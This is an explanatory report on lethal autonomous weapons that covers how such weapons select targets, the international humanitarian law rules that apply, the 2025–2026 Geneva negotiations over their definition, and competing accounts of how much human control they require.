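# How much human control autonomous weapons need, by weapon type and environment

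## How autonomous weapons work and what the law already requires

An autonomous weapon is one that identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention once a person has activated it. Diplomats usually call it a "lethal autonomous weapon system", or LAWS. Some of these weapons are old. Landmines fit the definition, as do the rapid-fire guns that shoot down missiles closing on a warship, the launchers that protect a tank against rockets, and certain loitering munitions, which are armed drones that circle an area, search for a target and destroy themselves in the attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, counts all of them as autonomous weapons in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026).

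Except for mines, armed forces have so far mostly used these weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians, with an operator watching who can step in. The ICRC sees these limits loosening as militaries invest in swarms, artificial intelligence for targeting, and weapons meant to attack a wider range of targets. States have debated limits in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty. In September 2026 the treaty's 128 parties agreed on basic elements for defining these weapons, as Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) reported. The states and the ICRC still word their definitions differently. The *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft by the states' Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS), covers weapons that can "identify, select, and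 engage a target", while the ICRC leaves out "identify".

### One attack, step by step

A commander who wants to destroy enemy air-defence radars before an air raid might use a loitering munition. The munition attacks when its sensor data matches a target profile, in this case the signal that a certain type of radar emits. Other weapons might use a heat shape, a speed or a weight. The profile describes a type of object rather than a particular object. Engineers settle much of it when they design the weapon, months or years before anyone knows where the fighting will be.

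The commander sets an area and a time, for example a square 20 kilometres on a side and two hours, and launches the weapon. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), found that humans choose a loitering weapon's target category, search area and loitering time in advance. After launch, the weapon's software compares data from its sensors with the target profile. When they match, the weapon dives on the source of the signal without anyone approving the strike.

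Software that recognises targets finds mathematical relationships in sensor data, and it can make mistakes that a person would not. Boulanin and Verbruggen cite an experiment in which researchers altered a picture of a lion too slightly for people to notice, and the software labelled it a library. In another, software identified objects with over 99 per cent confidence in images that meant nothing to people. Those experiments date from 2014 and 2015, and recognition software has improved a great deal since. But an enemy has good reason to look for such weaknesses and build decoys that exploit them, which makes a weapon less reliable in combat than on the test range.

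Even if the software works perfectly, the commander who launches the weapon knows only the kind of signal, the square and the two hours. She does not know which radar it will hit, if any, or exactly when or where in the square, so she cannot know who will be next to it. The environment triggers the weapon, and Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by SIPRI and the ICRC, call this the core problem with autonomous weapons. A pilot who fires a guided missile at a radar may also be mistaken about what she is hitting, but she has chosen one object, place and moment. If the missile only steers itself to that object, the ICRC does not count it as an autonomous weapon.

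None of this requires artificial intelligence. Boulanin and Verbruggen describe a landmine as following a single rule, which is to detonate if the weight on it is between X and Y kilogrammes. The mine's designer can predict exactly how the rule will work but not who will step on the mine, perhaps months later. Machine learning, in which software derives its rules from data, can add a second uncertainty because the people who use the weapon may be unable to explain why it selects its targets. In some designs, the software could keep changing after the weapon is activated.

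### Approval, veto and no intervention

"Autonomous" describes individual functions better than whole weapons. A drone may take off, navigate and land by itself while a person decides on every shot, and few people object to autonomy in flying. The functions that matter here are selecting a target and attacking it, which the ICRC calls the critical functions.

Human involvement in those functions comes in three degrees. In the first, a person must approve each attack. Robotic sentry guns have typically worked this way, with the gun detecting and tracking someone and a human in a command post deciding whether to fire. In the second, the weapon attacks unless a person stops it, as with many ship and tank defences against missiles. In the third, a person plays no part after activation, as with an ordinary landmine. Engineers and diplomats often describe these as having a human "in", "on" or "out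 of" the loop. A weapon that needs approval for every attack is not autonomous under the definition used here, although it may have another mode that needs no approval.

It is not entirely clear how many weapons work without human intervention. Boulanin and colleagues write that all existing autonomous weapons operate under direct human supervision, but they also say that supervising a landmine is impossible. The ICRC's claim that "almost all" are supervised is safer. Even when a weapon is labelled as supervised, how effective the operator's veto is depends on whether they have the time and information to use it.

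### The rules that already apply

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs the conduct of armed conflict, whatever technology is used. Much of it is in Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions, and most of the rules below also bind states as customary law. The descriptions of the rules condense accounts by Boulanin and colleagues and the ICRC. Some of the examples come from those accounts, and the rest are added for illustration.

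| Rule | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction (Articles 48, 51 and 52) | Attack only combatants, civilians while they take a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives | Soldiers may attack an army truck, but not a similar truck full of fleeing civilians |
| Ban on indiscriminate attacks (Article 51(4)) | Aim at a specific military objective, with means that can be so aimed and whose effects the attacker can limit | A commander may not release a weapon against troop carriers where civilian vehicles are likely to trigger it |
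| Proportionality (Article 51(5)(b)) | Refrain if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated | Destroying one supply truck does not justify killing dozens of people in the market beside it |
| Precautions in attack (Article 57) | Do everything feasible to verify the target, keep civilian harm low, and cancel if the facts change | An operator calls off a strike when a school bus stops beside the target |
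| Protection of persons *hors de combat*, "out of the fight" (Article 41) | Do not attack anyone who is surrendering or is defenceless through wounds or sickness | A soldier lying unconscious is no longer a lawful target |
| Legal review (Article 36) | Determine, when developing or acquiring a new weapon, whether the law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances | A software update that changes how a weapon selects targets calls for a new review |
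| Martens clause (Article 1(2)) | Where no treaty covers a case, people keep the protection of custom, "the principles of humanity" and "dictates of public conscience" | A state cannot argue that a weapon is lawful merely because no treaty mentions it |

An object is a "military objective" only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank qualifies by its nature and seldom stops qualifying, while a civilian bus that carries troops qualifies only by its use. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a bus that has returned to purely civilian service by the time the weapon strikes. The bus still matches the weapon's target profile because its shape and heat have not changed.

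"Indiscriminate" also has two meanings. Some weapons are indiscriminate by nature, and therefore unlawful in themselves, because nobody can direct them at a specific military objective, or limit their effects, in the normal circumstances of their use. Other weapons are lawful in themselves, but it is unlawful to use them in the wrong place or without understanding what might trigger them. The ICRC considers weapons "likely" to be indiscriminate by nature if their machine-learning software changes how they apply force after activation. This is the ICRC's interpretation of a general rule, and no treaty mentions such software.

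Most of these rules regulate "attacks", and lawyers disagree about when an attack by an autonomous weapon begins. On one interpretation, it begins when the weapon detects or selects a target. Boulanin et al. and the ICRC hold that it begins at activation, because anything in the area that fits the target profile is in danger from then on. In support, the ICRC cites the law on mines, under which several such rules already apply when a mine is laid. The activation view seems stronger, because if the attack began only at selection, the legal assessment would be due when, by definition, no human need be present to make it.

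That view places a heavy burden on the commander with her loitering munition. Before launch she must satisfy herself that every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in the square and at any point in the two hours, would be lawful, allowing for changes she can reasonably foresee. To judge proportionality, she must weigh civilian harm around a radar whose position she does not know against the military advantage. She may count the advantage of the air raid as a whole, because the strikes on the radars serve one common aim. The ICRC says that strikes without such a connection must each be justified separately.

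Her duty of precaution continues after launch, and a self-destruct mechanism does not fulfill it. The ICRC argues that if she could feasibly use another weapon that let her call off the strike and so spare civilians, the law may require her to use it.

All these duties fall on people and on the parties to the conflict (states and armed groups). Article 57 applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". A weapon cannot obey or break the law, and in 2019 the GGE affirmed that humans cannot transfer accountability to machines. Lawyers who agree on this still differ over how much of the judgement a person may build into software beforehand, and existing law does not explicitly settle the question. Boulanin and colleagues describe two schools. One sees only technical limits, so a more sophisticated weapon would need less control from its user during an attack. The other holds that deciding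 whether harm is "excessive" is a value judgement, which a person must make in context however good the sensors become.

### Three questions that the debate mixes

What the law now forbids, what it should forbid and what is ethically acceptable are separate questions, but people often confuse them when arguing about autonomous weapons. A ship's gun that shoots down a missile over empty sea breaks none of the rules in the table, so it overstates present law to say that these weapons "will invariably violate international humanitarian law", as Mary Wareham, a deputy director of Human Rights Watch, does in the organisation's press release *UN* (2025). Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, and its case is stronger as an argument about what a treaty should say.

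The ICRC is not always consistent about whether its proposals restate existing law or add to it. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict the rest to targets that are military objectives by nature. Its position paper describes such recommendations as "grounded in existing IHL principles and rules", and adds that a rigorous legal review should already produce many of the limits. The ICRC working paper of August 2026 calls the same two rules "additional and complementary to existing IHL". Both descriptions can be true if the general rules already prohibit most of these uses and a treaty would prohibit the rest and settle the dispute. But a state that rejects the ICRC's reading of the general rules has no specific duty to follow either proposal today. The elements that the GGE adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026 do not change that. According to a United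 Nations (2026) transcript, the group's chair described its mandate as formulating elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which leaves open whether they will ever be binding.

Ethics bears on both legal questions. Boulanin and colleagues distinguish between judging a weapon by its results, especially the risk to civilians, and judging the process that leads to someone being killed. A strict focus on process would require a person to reason about every use of force, which would rule out almost all autonomous weapons, except perhaps those that attack uninhabited military objects such as missiles. Judging the process also means considering mercy. A soldier may spare an enemy he could lawfully kill, but when a weapon fires automatically because a target matches its profile, the enemy can be spared only if a supervisor has the time and means to stop it. The Martens clause brings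 some of these ethical concerns into law, but it does not specify which weapons offend the public conscience.

Suppose a weapon attacks soldiers by their heat shape in a desert with no civilians for many miles. General IHL does not specifically ban it, although states that have joined the 1997 mine ban may not use victim-triggered mines. Whether its use was lawful would depend on whether the commander could ensure that it spared wounded and surrendering soldiers, and the ICRC finds it hard to envisage realistic combat without a significant risk that it would attack them. The ICRC's proposed treaty would ban the weapon even if the commander could ensure that they were spared. Someone who judges by results might accept the weapon if it saved lives overall, while someone who cares about the process would object even if every soldier it killed was a lawful target.

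## Which weapons count as autonomous

A treaty could ban the weapon in the desert only if the treaty's definition of an autonomous weapon covered it. A weapon outside the definition would be exempt from all the treaty's later rules on targets, areas, supervision and testing, although general IHL would still govern its use. States have therefore fought over the definition, and Pakistan's delegate thought they expected too much of it. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript of the debate on 31 August 2026, records the delegate's reminder that the defining paragraph "does not by itself prohibit anything" and that later negotiations could refine it. Pakistan worried more that states would narrow the paragraph to make it more precise and permanently exclude weapons of real concern.

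### The wording of 2025 and 2026

The GGE on LAWS rolling text of 18 December 2025 describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator stepping in. The parts have to work together but can be in different places, so a radar on a hill, a computer in a truck and a launcher in the next valley could make up one autonomous weapon. A weapon still counts if an operator sets the parameters of its targets, or if someone can use it without killing anyone. States may exclude certain types of weapon later.

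By August 2026 this characterisation had become paragraph 25 of the group's draft report, with an exclusion added. It does not cover a system when the personnel "planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack" determine the specific target or group of targets. Brazil understood the exclusion as keeping out fire-and-forget missiles, which armed forces have had for decades. Türkiye insisted on preserving the exclusion in full. The ICRC called the July draft of the paragraph workable and urged states not to reduce the paragraph's scope.

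The wording stayed open almost to the end. On 3 September the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, asked delegates to leave paragraph 25 alone because it might still change, according to that day's United Nations transcript. The next day he put a text on the screen and stated for the record how he understood it before the group adopted its report. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists the final report as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

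The text on the screen had "is capable of" where the 2025 text had "can". In the United Nations transcript of 4 September, the chair explains that these words govern everything that follows them, "including the manner of engagement". Whether a system counts as autonomous does not depend on its primary function or the purpose it was designed for. The group had considered, but not adopted, proposals based on purpose.

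The chair also explained that a "specific group of targets" means a group that the attackers have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. If they give the weapon only a category or class, and the weapon determines which objects within it to engage, the weapon still counts as autonomous. No delegation objected when he invited comments. The transcript is unofficial, and one sentence about the effects of a weapon is garbled, but the passages on capability and on groups are clear. A government could still dispute his explanation later because it is not part of the paragraph itself.

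A test based on capability is awkward to apply to a weapon with both autonomous and manual modes. Suppose a ship's gun can fire by itself in one mode, while in another a sailor chooses each target. The opening words always cover the gun, because it has the capability whichever mode is on. But the exclusion depends on what people do in a particular attack, so it would take the gun out whenever the sailor chooses. The most sensible way to reconcile the two is probably to apply duties that arise before use, such as testing, to every weapon with the capability, and to apply limits on attacks only when the attackers leave the choice of target to the weapon, though the chair did not spell this out. If the exclusion also covered the earlier duties, a state could avoid testing the autonomous mode by promising that its sailors would never use it.

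### What the disputed words would exclude

In September 2025 the draft required only that a weapon select and engage targets, and a few states wanted to restore the word "identify". *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025), a report for the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, says delegates meant different things by the word. Some meant recognising an object in the field that matches a target profile, which any autonomous weapon has to do. Others seemed to mean developing the profile. On that reading, a weapon would have to create its own target profile to count as autonomous, so a loitering munition that searches for a radar signal chosen by engineers would not count.

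In December 2025, the chair restored "identify" and added the sentence about operators setting parameters, which was meant to block the narrow reading. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that a few observers doubted the sentence was enough. Under the firmer 2026 wording, a weapon still counts as autonomous if a person determined "a set of potential targets or characteristics thereof", which describes a target profile fairly well. The United States found "or characteristics thereof" unclear and redundant, but it agreed that setting the criteria for a target should not stop a weapon from counting as autonomous.

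South Africa proposed the wording "positively identify", hoping to build reliability into the definition. But the owner of a weapon that regularly mistakes buses for troop carriers could then argue that it does not positively identify targets and is therefore not an autonomous weapon. Reliability makes more sense as a requirement for weapons that the definition already covers.

States have argued for longer over whether the definition should include the word "lethal". The word is in the group's mandate, but IHL does not classify weapons by whether they kill. Varella lists China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States among the states that want to keep it, and Brazil, Mexico, Sweden and Switzerland among those that consider it unnecessary. In August 2026 Russia asked for the words "causing death to a person", so that the definition would exclude cases where a weapon damaged only infrastructure.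 China wanted the definition to cover weapons designed to kill people.

A munition that attacks radars is designed to destroy equipment, but its warhead can also kill the radar's crew and anyone nearby. China's definition would probably exclude it. Under Russia's definition, its status might depend on whether anyone died, which nobody can know when reviewing the weapon or preparing to launch it.

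The United States, India and South Korea preferred "with lethal force". According to the United Nations transcript, New Zealand said in the afternoon debate that this phrase would exclude fewer weapons if it described what a weapon can do, and the chair's remark about the "manner of engagement" supports this point. On that reading, a weapon able to kill counts even when its user sends it against an empty vehicle. Defining weapons by their purpose can also cause disputes. India noted that the CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons uses the phrase "primarily designed to", and that states have disagreed about it since. India still preferred "designed to", which it considered different, but did not insist on it.

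Someone always builds, programs and launches the weapon, so "without intervention" can only rule out some kinds of human involvement. France took the phrase to cover a weapon that a person activates in advance, as long as the weapon then finds and engages the target itself. France would exclude a weapon that only steers if a person does the targeting. China asked the group to delete the sentence about potential targets because it feared the sentence would cover missiles over which people do intervene. But without that sentence, a government could argue that loading a list of vehicle types into a weapon counts as human intervention.

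A weapon should still count as autonomous if an officer can veto its attack. The chair's emphasis on capability supports this reading, because the weapon can complete the attack even if the officer does nothing. Someone could say that an officer who watches the weapon on a screen and lets it fire has intervened by deciding not to stop it. But on that reading, any weapon with a stop button would be exempt, even if its operator had only two seconds to press it.

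### The American definition

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. Sari (2026) notes that because the directive defines an operator as a person, the assessment reserved to the operator is a human one.

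The American definition contains neither "identify" nor "lethal", so in those respects it is broader than the wording American diplomats sought in Geneva, where they argued for including lethality. It is more permissive about weapons it calls semi-autonomous, which are "only intended to engage" individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. These include homing missiles that lock on to a target after launch, if the crew's procedures make it likely that the missile will find only the chosen target. The phrase "specific target groups" closely resembles the exclusion in paragraph 25. But "intended" refers to purpose, which the chair rejected as the test when explaining that paragraph.

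### Missiles that home and missiles that search

A homing missile that a warship's crew fires at an enemy ship they have chosen is not an autonomous weapon under either definition, even though its seeker detects the ship and steers the missile towards it, and often nobody can call it back. Paul Scharre of CNAS, a Washington think tank, told delegates in his *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015) that armed forces had used fire-and-forget weapons for over 70 years. He said people still controlled what these weapons destroyed, because they launched each missile at a specific target, and it generally had a narrow field of view and little ability to loiter.

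At long range, even this missile has to search a little. A missile flying at 300 metres a second takes about five and a half minutes to cover 100 kilometres, and a ship moving at 30 knots can travel five kilometres in that time. The missile therefore flies to where the ship should be and searches that area. If the crew knows of one ship there and has good reason to believe there are no others, the crew has still determined the specific target.

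Suppose a patrol aircraft finds three enemy warships sailing together, and the commander fires at the formation without saying which ship to hit. By the chair's explanation, this is also outside the definition, because the attackers have identified that formation. If the commander instead sends the missile to hit any warship of a certain class that enters a strait, the weapon is autonomous. The missile and its software might be the same in both attacks, but the attacks differ in how much the commander knew and decided before launch.

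The ICRC wanted the text to say "group of specific targets", so that attackers would have to determine each target in the group. Bangladesh and several other states agreed. The distinction would matter if a hospital ship had joined the three warships after the aircraft flew past. The text kept "specific group of targets", which Switzerland had warned could cover "all tanks in a populated area over an extended period of time". The chair's explanation rules out that broadest reading, because it treats a weapon that chooses among all those tanks as autonomous.

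His explanation does not deal with time. Brazil pointed out that a weapon directed at one specific target might search for it for hours or days, and the circumstances its users had assessed could change in the meantime. It proposed applying the exclusion only if the attackers also determined "the time and circumstances of the engagement". Ireland supported the addition and described the existing sentence as a loophole, because an operator's assessment becomes less reliable the longer and farther the weapon operates. Germany was interested but thought the wording might need work.

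Brazil and Ireland have the stronger argument. A person chooses the target both for a missile that reaches a known ship in five minutes and for a drone that hunts the same ship for two days. But after two days the ship may be in a harbour beside a passenger terminal, and that person may not know.

### Drones that finish the attack themselves

A pilot usually flies a small attack drone by video from its camera. An enemy can jam the radio link, often most strongly near the target, so that the pilot loses control just before impact. Terminal guidance is meant to solve this. While the link still works, the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen. Onboard software then tracks that patch of the image across frames and steers the drone toward the vehicle without a radio signal. In 2015, Scharre named jamming as one reason militaries might want autonomy, but also noted that drones could strike fixed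 targets approved in advance without choosing any themselves.

If the drone can only pursue the vehicle that the pilot marked, it belongs in the same category as the homing missile. The pilot chose the specific target, and the software controls only the last part of the flight. The drone would count as semi-autonomous under the American directive for the same reason.

Ukrainian forces have used drones like this against Russian vehicles. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, estimated in March 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the hit rate from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. Her estimate did not come from a controlled trial, and a hit rate depends heavily on whether one counts every drone launched or only those that got close enough to lock on. Makers have advertised lock-on ranges from a few hundred metres to a kilometre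 or two, but these claims need independent testing against moving vehicles, in smoke and under jamming.

Even a well-measured hit rate would not show whether a person or the weapon chose the target. In August 2026 the campaign group Stop Killer Robots told the GGE that there were a growing number of reports of autonomous weapons being tested and used in battle, including systems that could detect and kill people autonomously. The statement did not identify a weapon or an incident, so it is weak evidence about any particular drone in Ukraine.

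If the marked vehicle disappears behind a house, the software could abort the attack, continue towards where it last saw the vehicle, or look for another vehicle that resembles it. A drone that is allowed to switch to another vehicle is autonomous on the chair's explanation, because the pilot has not determined which vehicle it will hit if the first choice fails. At 100 kilometres an hour, the drone covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds, so it threatens far fewer vehicles than a munition that circles for two hours. That may justify lighter limits, but one of the vehicles within its view could still be an ambulance.

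Tracking software can also jump to the wrong vehicle, for example when two vehicles pass each other in dust. At least if this is rare, it looks more like a homing missile going astray than a weapon selecting a target. If the pilot's unit knows that it happens often and still sends the drone down a crowded road, the ban on indiscriminate attacks becomes relevant, whether or not the drone counts as autonomous.

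The difference between a drone that keeps to its target and one that may choose another can be a few lines of software. An inspector may be unable to detect that software from the outside, and a unit could install it overnight. Under the American wording, a state could argue that a drone with the extra function is semi-autonomous because the state intends its pilots to use it only against marked vehicles. The chair's capability test makes that argument harder, but it does not settle whether an installed but locked function counts as a capability, and a state that owns thousands of such drones would have a strong reason to say it does not.

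## What human control consists of

The definition determines which weapons a rule on human control would cover, but not how much control the rule would require. Almost every government in the Geneva talks says that people must keep some control. Even Russia, which sees no need for new restrictions, called human control "an important element" in complying with IHL, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026), a transcript of a preparatory meeting that September. Russia added that each state should decide what form the control takes, so a government could accept human control on those terms without changing anything it does.

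### Two premises

The British organisation Article 36, which shares its name with the treaty article on weapon reviews, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. In a 2016 background paper, its managing partner, Richard Moyes, based the demand for such control on two premises. The first is that people broadly consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a fire button because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise substantive control. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016) starts from the same two premises.

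The first premise excludes very little, since somebody always lays the mine or launches the munition. The premise about the button excludes more. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, imagine a person in a room who must fire a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light bulb comes on, without knowing what the target is or why. A fighter pilot who shoots at an aircraft beyond visual range also relies entirely on sensors and computers, but she judges whether to fire by combining what they show her with what she knows about the missile, the possible targets and the wider situation.

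So a weapon can fall outside the definition of autonomy and still lack human control. A soldier who approves a sentry gun's every shot may have little more control than the person who presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on. A crew may also have good control over a homing missile even though nobody can call it back.

Neither premise specifies how much a person must understand. Article 36 used the word "meaningful" to show that this was undecided, and pointed out that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would leave the same question open.

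### What different accounts require

Horowitz and Scharre derived their standard from existing practice. They looked at infantry raids, air combat, bombing, naval warfare and the automatic defences that at least 30 countries then owned, and found three things in common. People make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to judge whether the attack is lawful. Testing and training ensure that they can control the weapon effectively.

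Horowitz and Scharre do not require that anyone be able to stop the weapon after launch. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who campaign for limits on autonomous weapons, asked in 2014 for both this ability and "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area". Horowitz and Scharre replied that soldiers have lacked such awareness since at least the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock. They are right that "full" awareness is unrealistic. But a rock lands within seconds, roughly where the thrower aimed it, so it is a poor precedent for a munition that spends two hours searching for a target.

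Roff and Moyes ask for predictable, reliable and transparent technology, and for a user with accurate information about the technology, the intended outcome and the context. They also require accountability and timely human action, with "a potential for timely intervention". The intervention requirement goes beyond Horowitz and Scharre's account, but by less than it first appears, because Roff and Moyes allow "another system, process, or human" to intervene, and "timely" may mean anything from picoseconds to days. A circuit that destroys the munition when its battery runs low might meet the requirement.

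Article 36 sets a stricter requirement by demanding control over "individual attacks". Legally, an attack can include several strikes on several objects, but it must be limited in space and time. Otherwise a government could call a week of fighting one attack and assess its lawfulness only once. Moyes feared that autonomous weapons would broaden the concept in this way, and argued that a machine must not go from one attack to the next without a new human judgement.

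Boulanin and colleagues sort control by what it acts on:

- the weapon's parameters of use, such as its target types, time, area and effects, and mechanisms for deactivating it;
- the environment, for example using the weapon only where there are no civilians, or keeping them out while it operates;
- the interaction between human and machine, which lets the user supervise and intervene.

Boulanin et al. mainly add that changing a weapon's surroundings counts as control, so a fence that keeps villagers away from a sentry gun is part of how its owners control it. Horowitz and Scharre, and Roff and Moyes, treat the surroundings mostly as something the user must know about. Boulanin et al. want a combination of all three kinds of control, sufficient for the user to be reasonably certain of the weapon's effects and able to limit them. Their account is the most practical, but they do not specify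 how much of one kind can make up for a lack of another.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more abstract test in 2018, with two conditions. "Tracking" requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. "Tracing" requires that its actions trace back to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what it can do and accepts that others may hold them responsible for what it does.

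The commander whose loitering munition searches for radars has a reason to spare a hospital, but the munition responds only to radar signals. If she draws the search area to exclude the hospital, the arrangement as a whole responds to her reason even though the software has not changed. The test also explains the problem in the light bulb example, where nothing the person thinks about the target affects whether the weapon fires. The test would be hard to apply as law because an inspector would have to establish whose reasons count and how reliably the weapon responds to them.

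These accounts differ partly because people want control for different purposes. According to Horowitz and Scharre, some people see it as a way to comply with existing law, while others see it as an additional requirement that a weapon could fail even if its use were otherwise lawful. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) gives one reason for going beyond existing law, which is that human empathy can restrain killing. *Filling the Empty Box*, an essay for the European Society of International Law, argues from human dignity that humans alone should make decisions affecting people's lives in war.

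### Sharkey's five levels

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, ranked weapons by how the human and the computer program divide the work.

| Level | Division of work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A human deliberates about a target before initiating any attack | Officers study a bridge for two days and then order an air strike on it |
| 2 | A program provides a list of targets and a human chooses which to attack | Software marks twenty possible radars on satellite images, and an officer picks three |
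| 3 | A program selects the target and a human must approve before the attack | A sentry gun tracks a figure, and a soldier in a command post decides whether it fires |
| 4 | A program selects the target and a human has restricted time to veto | A ship's gun will fire at an incoming missile in five seconds unless a sailor stops it |
| 5 | A program selects the target and initiates the attack without human involvement | A loitering munition dives on a radar that nobody has seen |

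Levels 3, 4 and 5 correspond to approval, veto and no intervention. Sharkey distrusted even level 3, because people tend to accept what a computer proposes. Level 2 can also slide into level 3. An officer who must pick three radars out of twenty has to compare them. If she can instead approve the whole list with one click, the program in effect selects all twenty targets and she only approves them, as at level 3.

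A larger gap in the scale is that it leaves out place, time and target. A ship's gun that fires by itself over empty sea for ten minutes and a munition that hunts vehicles in a city for a day are both at level 5. In Boulanin and colleagues' terms, Sharkey ranks only human-machine interaction. Some proposed rules assign a minimum level to each kind of weapon, but a level means little unless the rule also limits where and for how long the weapon operates.

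### Control before and after activation

A person can control an autonomous weapon before activation by limiting what it may attack, where and for how long. After activation, control means supervising the weapon and being able to stop or redirect it. Several governments think limits set before activation can be enough. In a United Nations transcript from the GGE's final session, Israel says people may exercise judgement through design, mission planning and the decision to activate, without supervising every stage.

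Ireland wanted people to keep the capacity to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore objected that an air-defence weapon may have only seconds to respond, too little time for a person to intervene meaningfully. Finland added that every weapon has a point of no return.

Limits can sometimes replace supervision. Suppose that in any ten minutes there is a 1 per cent chance that a displaced family stops beside the enemy radar, and that the family then stays. The chance that the family is there is 1 per cent if the munition strikes ten minutes after launch, and about 11 per cent if it strikes after two hours. The commander can bring the risk back to about 1 per cent by cutting the search to ten minutes, or by giving an operator a video link that lets him notice and stop nine in ten such strikes. The shorter search misses some radars, but it reduces this risk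 about as much as the video link does.

The numbers are invented, and a real commander could use such a calculation only for dangers that she foresees and can roughly estimate. She may not foresee that her own side will capture the radar, that its crew will surrender or that a ceasefire will begin. The two-hour limit shortens the period in which these events can occur, but it does not let her respond if she learns of one. Article 36 adds that the commander's intentions may also change.

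A commander's legal duty to cancel an attack if the facts change continues after launch, but if nobody is watching, she may never learn that they have changed. Norway therefore told the GGE that a determination before activation is sometimes enough, but not always. Pakistan distinguished a commander's care from her capacity to control the weapon. A commander who is careful at launch has met a standard of conduct but may still be unable to affect what the weapon does next.

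Norway replied to Singapore that Ireland's wording did not require constant control. If the law calls for a judgement at some point, people must be able to apply that judgement to the weapon at that point. This seems workable for a ship's gun. A sailor supervising the gun cannot judge each missile, but can decide whether the gun should be on and switch it off when an airliner approaches. This does not show how well supervisors do so in practice.

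Finland also suggested that a weapon's own software could abort an attack at any point. That could protect civilians, but the software would abort only in circumstances that engineers had specified beforehand. Like the other limits set before activation, it may not work when something unforeseen happens.

Supervision cannot replace limits, because an enemy can jam the link to the weapon. Limits alone are enough when nothing the commander could plausibly learn after activation would change her decision, or when she would learn it too late for any weapon to respond. A five-minute missile flight towards a lone warship usually meets that condition, but a two-hour search over land usually does not, unless the area is very well known and empty.

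### How the 2026 text words the requirement

The requirement became weaker in some respects between drafts. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the November 2024 version would have prohibited using autonomous weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". By December 2025, the GGE on LAWS rolling text described "human judgement and control" as "needed" to ensure compliance with international law, and listed measures by which states "should" ensure it.

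In August 2026, paragraph 36 of the draft report still required "human judgement and control", and clarified that this did not mean constant direct human control. During the final week, the chair reversed the order to "control and human judgement". Israel welcomed the change because the older phrase, as a single concept, was easily read as requiring ongoing control over the weapon. The United Kingdom argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that armed forces need.

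But in the new word order, "human" describes only "judgement". Pakistan warned that someone might conclude from this that a machine could control itself. Human Rights Watch (2026) asked the group to put "human" before both words. Belgium recalled that even "human judgement and control" had been a compromise for states that wanted "meaningful human control".

The chair's proposal also said that human beings exercise control "directly or indirectly, provided they determine" that the use will comply with IHL. Pakistan objected to "provided" because a state might claim to meet the requirement by making that determination in good faith, regardless of how well it could restrain the weapon afterwards. Israel considered the clause too strict because it might require a human determination for each use.

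The reversed phrase survived into the elements that the group adopted on 4 September. The chair later summarised them as requiring control and human judgement to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", with a specification of how people exercise them. Most of the older measures were still in his text during the final week:

| Measure in December 2025 | In the chair's final-week text | Main dispute |
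|---|---|---|
| A responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses legal obligations, with regard for ethics | Still there | Israel wanted to keep only the chain of command |
| Limits on types of targets, duration, area and number of engagements | Still there, without the number of engagements | Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC wanted the number back, while Denmark welcomed its deletion |
| No significant change to mission parameters by the system without human intervention | Still there, with a human executing or authorising any substantial change | Belgium feared that a manufacturer's employee could give the authorisation |
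| Timely deactivation, or mechanisms such as self-destruction | Still there, as timely deactivation or neutralisation | The United States preferred a duty "to the extent feasible" |
| A defined perimeter, and use only against military objects | No longer a separate measure | The ICRC asked for a restriction to military objectives by nature |

The list of measures had apparently moved into paragraph 36 by 4 September, when Türkiye cited the measure on mission parameters as paragraph 36(d) and the legal reviews as paragraph 37 instead of 39.

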